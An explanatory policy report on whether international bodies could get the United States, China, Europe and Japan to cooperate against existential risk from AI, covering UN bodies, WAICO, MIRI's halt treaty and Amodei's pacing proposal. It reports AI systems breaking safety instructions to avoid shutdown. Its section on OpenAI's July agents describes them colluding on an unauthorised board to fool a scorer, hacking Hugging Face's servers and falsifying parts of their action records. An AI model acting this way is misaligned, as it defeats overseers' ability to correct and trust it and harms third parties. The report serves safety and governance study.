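# Could an international body on AI get the United States, China, Europe and Japan to cooperate on avoiding existential risk?

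## The question and the bodies that already exist

In international governance of AI, states try to agree on common rules and institutions for a technology that people everywhere use but a few companies in a few countries build. Part of this work concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The question is whether an international body could get the United States, China, Europe and Japan to cooperate on avoiding such an outcome.

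Governments returned to the question in the summer of 2026. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts under a UN mandate, published its *Preliminary Report*. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Governments met in Geneva on 6 July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 16 July, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). None of these bodies has authority over what a developer builds.

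Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, and many scenarios of extinction through AI assume something like it. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), explains that in September 2026 the US administration ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for all AI, without changing the legal definition. An American official who uses that term may therefore mean any AI, including simple systems such as spam filters.

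### How AI could cause an existential catastrophe

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct them or switch them off. The Panel found that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes such tests less reliable. Loss of control would be an existential risk only if a system were capable enough to defeat every attempt to correct it. Such a system might arrive early through automated AI research, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI. By mid-2026 developers were reportedly using AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress.

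Lawmakers have begun to treat the problem as an ordinary subject of legislation. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, points to California's Senate Bill 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate. As the title suggests, loss of control comes in degrees, and most of them, such as an agent wiping a company's database, fall far short of extinction.

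Misuse means deliberately using AI to do mass harm. Biological weapons come closest to an existential risk, because an engineered pathogen spreads by itself. According to the Panel, studies show that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed for a bioengineered agent, but the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, though it is hard to see how they alone would end humanity. In spring 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

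AI could lead to conflict between states even if no system malfunctions and no terrorist misuses one. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from superintelligence might attack first, perhaps by sabotaging data centres, and the conflict could escalate. AI in early-warning or command systems could also shorten the time leaders have to decide whether an alarm is real, which is dangerous between nuclear powers. These concerns rest on strategic reasoning more than measurement, and the Panel cannot measure the risks because its founding resolution confines it to the non-military domain. It does warn that pure competition between companies and countries leads to a "race to the bottom". Rivalry also makes loss of control more likely, because a government afraid of falling behind has a reason to skip tests.

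How likely any of this is remains in dispute. In a United Nations press release (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said it had found that as capabilities grow, science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. That is much weaker than a forecast of extinction. A catastrophe need not be existential, since humanity would recover from a pandemic that killed a hundred million people. Governments still face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, because by the time they have proof, it may be too late to act on it.

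### Why the risks cross borders, and why these four powers

Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can retrain the model to remove its protections against misuse. An AI agent on the internet can reach machines in any country, and a pathogen crosses borders with its hosts. A state that regulated its own developers perfectly would still be exposed to risks from developers elsewhere. If it alone slowed its developers down, it might only give a rival the lead. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, argues in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that no country can deal with the technology on its own.

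The United States and China have the most influence over frontier AI. In 2025, according to figures the Panel cites, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. A limit that both governments agreed on would cover most frontier AI, but it would cover much less if either stayed out.

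Neither Europe nor Japan could order an American or Chinese laboratory to stop, but both sell things that chipmakers cannot easily buy elsewhere. "Europe" here means the European Union, its member states and the United Kingdom, which often act separately. The EU has a binding AI Act, while the UK, outside the EU, sets its own AI policy. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Japanese firms supply chipmaking materials and equipment, and Japan's government started the Hiroshima Process, a G7 effort on voluntary rules for AI developers. Europe and Japan also train and employ many researchers.

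The question leaves out Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. Any agreement that worked through the chip supply would need TSMC's cooperation.

### What a coordination body can do

A coordination body is a standing organisation through which states share information, set rules, check compliance or act jointly. Six functions cover most of the possibilities, in roughly rising order of what they demand from governments:

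1. Assess evidence. Scientists review the research and publish what they find, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Governments give up very little.
2. Set standards. States or experts agree on how developers should test a model, or on a compute threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the quantity above which a rule applies.
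3. Pass on warnings. Through an incident channel, an agreed line between governments, each tells the others about serious AI incidents. The sender has to admit to a rival that something went wrong.
4. Inspect. Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material through safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection. Inspectors of AI might need to enter data centres or examine models, and so come close to commercial and military secrets.
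5. Enforce. The body, or its members on its behalf, punishes a breach, for instance with trade restrictions.
6. Develop jointly. States pool money, chips and researchers to build frontier AI together, and give up the hope of a national lead. The usual comparison is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

The order is approximate, because two rivals might well share a laboratory for harmless research long before they let each other's inspectors in.

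A body's purpose determines how many of these functions it needs. A halt is an agreed stop to raising frontier AI capability, with no fixed end date. It would be hard to sustain without inspection and some penalty for cheating. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rise without stopping it, would present the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Supporters of non-stop development, who want to continue with no agreed halt or slowdown, could make do with shared evidence, common standards and warnings.

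### The bodies that exist

Six multilateral arrangements come closest to the job. They overlap in subject but differ a great deal in who belongs.

| Body | Founded | Which of the four belong | Powers | Existential risk in the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | No states as members; scientists from all four | Publishes assessments | Not by name; covers loss of control and misuse, excludes military AI |
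| UN Global Dialogue | August 2025; first met July 2026 | Open to all four | Discussion | Not by name; excludes military AI |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed July 2026 | China only | Exchange, training, work on standards | No; "safe" AI in general terms |
| AI summits | November 2023 | All four take part | Non-binding declarations | Catastrophic harm at the first summit, less since |
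| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | United States, EU, UK and Japan; not China | Joint testing and shared methods | No; technical work on advanced AI |
| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | United States, EU, UK and Japan have signed; not China | Binds states that ratify it | No; human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

The UN panel, called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is the strongest of these bodies at assessing evidence. According to its website, the General Assembly created it by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Its members serve in a personal capacity and include two Americans, two Chinese, one Japanese, one Briton and ten people from EU member states. The members broadly agree with the *Preliminary Report*, though they need not endorse every point. The report is about as close as anyone has come to a common American, Chinese, European and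 Japanese view of the danger, but it is the view of scientists and binds no government.

The panel's distance from governments was deliberate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries fought any channel for political influence. At the IPCC, governments review drafts and approve the summaries, and an assessment cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel is faster, reporting every year, and more independent. But because governments' own diplomats don't have to accept the text, a government that dislikes the findings can ignore them more easily. Oweke also notes that the founding resolution left the rules of procedure vague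 and that four of the forty experts hold their main jobs at large US technology companies.

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue, where the panel presents its work. The United Nations describes it as a platform for all governments and other interested parties to discuss cooperation and exchange lessons. Because all governments can take part, the proposed themes include access to computing, open-source models and training for developing countries, as well as safe and trustworthy AI. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the Dialogue, said developing countries in particular fear being left behind for good, in a UN News interview republished by Global Issues. That fear is reasonable, but it is separate from the risk of extinction. The panel will publish its next annual report before the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York in May 2027, according to the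 Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

WAICO goes further in the same direction. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A year later President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its aims include steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The practical programme is more modest. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), on the organisation's priorities, lists helping developing countries, matching technology suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. The RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities,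 adds technical standards and open-source software.

Membership is the plainer limit, since the United States, Japan, the UK and the EU's member states appear on none of the published lists. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) repeats a Reuters count in which the first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. Eight more, among them Iran, Viet Nam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members, with China the first to ratify, according to Yicai (*外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Xinhua reports that China has also assured prospective members that joining will put no unnecessary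 constraints on their AI development. That assurance is attractive to states that want technology and training, but discouraging for anyone hoping that WAICO might one day restrain frontier AI, including China's.

The AI summits, by contrast, have had the right participants but hardly any institution behind them. At Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023, the United States, China, the EU, the UK and Japan all signed a declaration that accepted the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China did not join the ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States and the UK refused to sign the statement in Paris in February 2025. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, but by then the summits had shifted their focus towards spreading AI's benefits. Each host sets the theme, and there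 is no permanent secretariat to hold governments to their earlier promises.

The summits did produce the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and a network of AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published an early version of the report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. The UN panel draws on it heavily. The network has ten founding members, including the United States, the EU, the UK, France and Japan, which agreed to form it around the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises on actual models, which is closer to the technical core of the problem than anything the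 UN does. Several governments have also moved away from the word "safety". The British institute now has "security" in its name, the American one has "standards and innovation", and the network describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only one of the six designed to legally bind states in how they govern AI. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The United States, the EU and the UK signed the convention in September 2024, and Japan signed in February 2025. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council. But the convention is about AI's effects on people's rights, democracy and the courts. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, the areas where a government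 would be most likely to put its most dangerous systems.

### What no body yet does

The six bodies cover the lower end of the list of six functions fairly well. Governments already have assessments, possibly more than they read. Standards work is under way in several places, including the older technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization, but there is no compute threshold that all four powers accept. The Panel judges the existing venues for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists to be "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and calls a UN-based platform a promising option. Readers may discount that recommendation a little because the Panel is itself a UN body, but its description of the other venues is fair.

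The first gap is in warnings between governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep public databases of AI incidents, and EU rules will require providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents. Neither arrangement lets one government alert another within hours that a model has escaped its developer's control. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, but no multilateral body runs an incident channel that includes all four powers.

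No international body inspects frontier AI development, and inspection is weak even within countries. The Panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. An international inspectorate would therefore be asking for access that many national authorities do not have at home. No international body can penalise a state for reckless frontier development. The Panel's report suggests that coalitions of countries may need to pool data, money and computing power to develop AI jointly, but the purpose is to give countries without frontier AI a share in it, not to replace the race between those that have it.

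Military AI falls outside most of this work. The resolution that set up the two UN bodies excludes it, and the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence. States do discuss military AI elsewhere, mainly in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Those talks do not cover a race between two governments to build superintelligence.

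## The case for a treaty that halts superintelligence

No existing body can order a developer to stop. Some researchers think states must agree on a binding halt before anyone builds superintelligence, and then hold every country to it. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned of extinction through AI for more than two decades. Four of its researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 and a conference version in July 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) argues for a halt that could last decades.

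### Why only a halt would do

The argument starts from how developers make AI. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes trillions, until the model performs well. Nobody can reliably tell from those weights what goals the model has, or set its goals by editing them. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend, therefore depends on training and testing from the outside. Even in today's weaker systems, this has not stopped users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on course to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence.

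Experts disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's position, calls extinction the "default outcome" if governments do not halt development. Most researchers are far less certain. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues build their case on that 10%, a risk no regulator would accept from a nuclear plant. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* relies on a weaker premise, that in some realistic scenarios humanity dies or loses power unless restraint gives alignment research more time. A reader can therefore reject MIRI's pessimism and still accept this step in the argument. But the survey figures are opinions about something that has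 never happened, and a government could reasonably want firmer evidence before giving up so much.

With most technologies, people learn from accidents. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes. A superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody able to study what went wrong, and the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems that capable. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a developer could train a dangerous one without noticing. This is why the draft sets its limits well short of the point where danger is expected.

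Nuclear non-proliferation counts as a broad success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs outside the treaty. If the earlier steps of the argument are right, a ban on superintelligence with four such exceptions would have failed completely, because it would matter little which country's developer made the mistake.

A cautious state cannot protect itself alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

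These premises show that states need to act together, but they do not yet show that states need a halt, because strict licensing or a single joint laboratory would also be collective action. Supporters of a halt reply that regulators and international experts don't know how to align a superintelligence any more than the companies do, so nobody could check whether a licensed system was aligned. They also reject waiting for clearer danger signs, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one, which would take much more invasive monitoring. They concede that a short pause in which AI systems did the alignment research might work, but it would require trusting those systems before anyone had solved alignment.

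This last part of the case is weaker than the rest. If researchers learn about alignment mainly by studying more capable models, an early halt would also prevent some of that learning, which is an argument for slowing development instead. MIRI's position depends on AI becoming dangerous before researchers can learn enough from those models to align it, and nobody has shown that this will happen.

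### A coalition run by two governments

The draft gives control to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would act only by consensus, so each could block the other. The Coalition Technical Body, under the Council, would register chips, review training runs and update the technical rules. Its director-general could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

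Europe and Japan would start without a vote. Scher and colleagues expect the Council might later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, and the Netherlands and Japan fit that description because of their chipmaking equipment. They propose starting with two members for speed, since each additional member with a veto makes the rules harder to change. Taiwan could not easily sign as a state, so the draft suggests copying the arrangement under which the IAEA already inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites.

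MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares cooperation between rivals on a halt to wartime alliances. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union once Germany invaded it, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The comparison helps explain why rivals might cooperate, but it makes the plan look more achievable than it is, because in both cases the enemy had already invaded. MIRI acknowledges the possible objection that the threat from AI is neither clear nor external, and expects the threat to become clearer with time.

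### What developers could still train

The central rule is a set of compute thresholds. The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, gives a sense of scale.

| Training compute | Rule | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | About a week on 16 H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report; approval from both American and Chinese inspectors | Up to about two years on the same chips |
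| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exemptions | DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Ban, with possible exemptions | A tenth of the limit for new models |

In the middle band, the developer hands over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute before training starts. Inspectors on site check that the code uses only approved techniques. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it finds something alarming. It can also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical models and self-driving cars, even above the upper limit.

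The draft treaty's upper limit on training compute is well below the frontier. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones of that size. The draft's precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they already had.

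The thresholds reflect the training methods of mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues accept that the same compute produces a more capable model each year. Governments signing today would probably need lower thresholds. The draft also assumes that existing models can do little to speed up AI research and are therefore safe to leave running. This is less plausible than it was in 2025, now that developers reportedly use AI to write most of their new code.

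### Which chips governments must register

A limit on training would do little if people could hide the chips, so each government would have to find every cluster in its territory with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would cover many organizations besides the big companies but almost no individuals.

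Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and bring them into monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. A small laboratory might have to move its chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. The draft sets the number at 16 because anyone hiding that many chips would need about two years to reach the upper limit.

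Inspectors would monitor new chips starting at the factory, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The narrow supply chain makes this more plausible, since Nvidia designs most AI chips and their production depends on TSMC and ASML. It is less clear how well inspectors could check what registered chips are doing.

### Limits on research

The most unusual obligation concerns research into better algorithms. Developers improve AI both by using more compute and by finding better algorithms, so a cap on compute alone would still allow progress through algorithms. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over two years. A later analysis by MIRI suggests that the decline might be as fast as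 60-fold a year, which would cut the time to about seven months. Single discoveries can also bring large gains at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways of spreading training across many small sites, where inspectors would miss it;
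- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the Technical Body, with a representative from every member state, would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. No member could permit prohibited research, or help with it through funding, teaching or publishing. Every government would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish those who broke them. Inspectors could interview scientists, keep track of where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

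The draft treaty would allow and encourage work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling. But this work is hard to separate from the research the treaty would prohibit, because a better way to train a medical model may be a better way to train any model.

### States that stay out, and states that leave

Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. Requests from non-members to buy chips, or the machines that make them, would be denied by default. Scher and colleagues believe that these rules, together with American and Chinese influence, offers of security and sanctions where necessary, would lead nearly every other state to join.

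A state that refused to sign would lose access to hardware. If a state tried to build superintelligence, members would go further, normally starting with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The draft calls these last-resort steps protective actions.

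Leaving the treaty would be almost as hard as refusing to join. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to export or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After that, it could face the same protective actions as any other outsider. Few governments have accepted an exit clause like this, and the draft acknowledges that the clause goes beyond the precedents it identifies.

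### How the halt would end

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions: years of proven success in alignment research, agreement among experts that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Members would review the treaty every three years, but only the Council could amend it, so either Washington or Beijing could keep the main restrictions in place for as long as it liked. This would help prevent the halt from being lifted too early, but it could also prolong the halt after good evidence emerged that superintelligence could be built safely.

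### Japan under the agreement

If Japan joined, it would have to search its companies and universities for clusters above the limit, register them and move the small ones in the first 120 days. It would also set up an agency for restricted research. Its chip-equipment makers would need the Council's consent for each sale of machines for making AI chips, even to a factory inside Japan, so China could veto a sale between two Japanese firms.

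A year later, a Japanese company plans to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It reports the plan, and an American and a Chinese inspector approve it in writing. Halfway through the run, China suspects that the company is using undeclared chips at a second site to push the total past 10²⁴ FLOP. China notifies Japan, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

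If the explanation doesn't satisfy China, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The United States would have to agree. Japan would then have 24 hours to open the site, during which officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Japan and China must both accept the inspectors. If the inspectors found a breach, the Council could order extra monitoring, make Japan give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions.

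The procedure is fast and fairly detailed, and it would probably work if Japan were the suspect. It would work much less well against the United States or China, because a challenge inspection requires consensus and each could use its seat on the Council to block one. The draft compensates by having each of the two verify the other's compliance through its own intelligence services. Compliance by the two powers that matter most would therefore depend on what each could learn about the other and do in response, much as arms control did in the Cold War.

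### Two shorter calls for a ban

*A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024 by the London-based campaign group ControlAI, proposes preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The plan starts with national laws and licensing, then adds international institutions to keep the ban in place, so governments could begin before the United States and China agree. The 20-year figure is a guess about how long the work would take.

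The Statement on Superintelligence, organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, is far shorter. It asks for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. This range of signatories suggests that opposition to superintelligence does not follow party lines in the United States. It is weaker evidence of support for MIRI's terms, since no signatory had to accept a limit on university research or a right to bomb data centres.

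Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty. MIRI's summary describes a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure lines between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test verification together only after these steps. MIRI observed that by autumn 2026, AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. This is closer to MIRI's position but still well short of a halt.

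### Free inquiry, the missing end date and the risk of war

Limits on research would intrude on science. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defend them as the lesser intrusion, because if algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those instead. Scher and colleagues also point to American law, which since 1946 has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. That precedent is uncertain, because the US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law is compatible with free speech. The law also covers a narrow subject, mostly weapons, while research on general-purpose AI goes on in thousands of companies and universities.

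Some critics fear that the treaty's powers would help authoritarian governments, which could use a register of researchers for other purposes. A government that already watches its scientists closely would find the treaty's demands convenient. Supporters reply that superintelligence itself would be worse, since perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling it. That may be right, but it compares the treaty with the worst alternative.

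The draft sets no end date, on the grounds that nobody knows how hard alignment is and any fixed date would be arbitrary. A five-year pause might reduce the risk a good deal and still be too short. MIRI compares the pause to a wartime alliance, whose members don't agree in advance on the day the war will end. But an army can see when its enemy surrenders. If the draft is right that the hardest difficulties appear only in very capable systems, the evidence that it is safe to end the pause would have to come from research on models too weak to have those difficulties. The proposed monitored project might address this by advancing in small steps, but the draft doesn't say how anyone would decide that the first step was safe. Meanwhile, every year of delay would postpone whatever medicine and prosperity better AI might bring.

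The danger of war is the most serious of the three objections. MIRI replies that this danger exists even without a treaty, because a government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might attack. The draft treaty is meant to make such attacks rarer and smaller. The attacker must have credible evidence, keep the action proportionate, state publicly what would end it, and stop once the project stops. The attacker may not annex territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards.

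Those rules might well limit the damage if the target is a small state with one secret data centre, but they would help much less if the target has nuclear weapons. A country outside the treaty has promised nothing and could treat the strike as an ordinary act of war. If the United States or China carried out the attack, it would sit on the Council that judged the attack, and the Council decides by consensus.

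## The case for slowing development by agreement

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is less than the halt that MIRI proposes. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and, as Fortune (2026) reported, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

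The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace development is a good response. The letter gives no specific evidence for any of them. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz) reports that OpenAI endorsed the letter and expected a need for pacing "at some point in the future". The signatories turned to the government because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this problem.

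Six weeks later Amodei went further. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The evidence for this was mixed at the time. IFP notes that Anthropic's newest models scored above the earlier trend in the company's own tests, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November many forecasters expected faster progress than before. Amodei's second reason was an incident at OpenAI.

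### What OpenAI's agents did in July

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was meant to work alone, and OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a message board that nobody had authorised. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how the scoring worked, and got into its servers.

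The agents cooperated to a surprising degree. One gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ruined their chances at their own tasks to collect information for the group. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, yet over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

Nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

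That forecast is Amodei's own and goes well beyond what the investigators found. The agents were pursuing a better test score. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. Still, agents pursuing a narrow goal can do great damage if they ignore every limit, and these agents did ignore limits they understood. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

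### Amodei's three steps

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take long enough over each one to align it and protect it against misuse, and that outsiders confirm this. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling advanced AI. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing avoids one weakness in the case for a halt, because researchers could still study stronger models as developers built them.

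In the plan's first step, each frontier developer would give a team of embedded evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow.

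The Hugging Face investigation was a small trial of the idea. The three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, received more than a thousand complete transcripts and took no payment. They learned a great deal that no outsider could have found alone. But they were there at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important without a note in the text.

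In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This depends on the evaluators, because a company that slowed down would want proof that its competitors had done the same. It also depends on governments, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. The companies would need legal permission or a government rule that bound them all.

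Europe and Japan would belong to this group of democracies from the start, whereas MIRI's draft treaty gives them no vote at first. But they might have less influence than membership suggests, because most of the companies concerned are American and the US government could impose much of the second step on its own.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei describes several levels of agreement, which ABC News sets out from the easiest to the hardest:

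1. Governments ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons with AI.
2. They agree to test models before release for cyber and biological risks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself without human help.

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

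He says the steps need not come in strict order, and a ban on AI-made biological weapons could indeed come first. But a speed limit, the hardest part of the third step, depends on the second step, because an American president who had no way to slow American companies would have nothing to offer Beijing.

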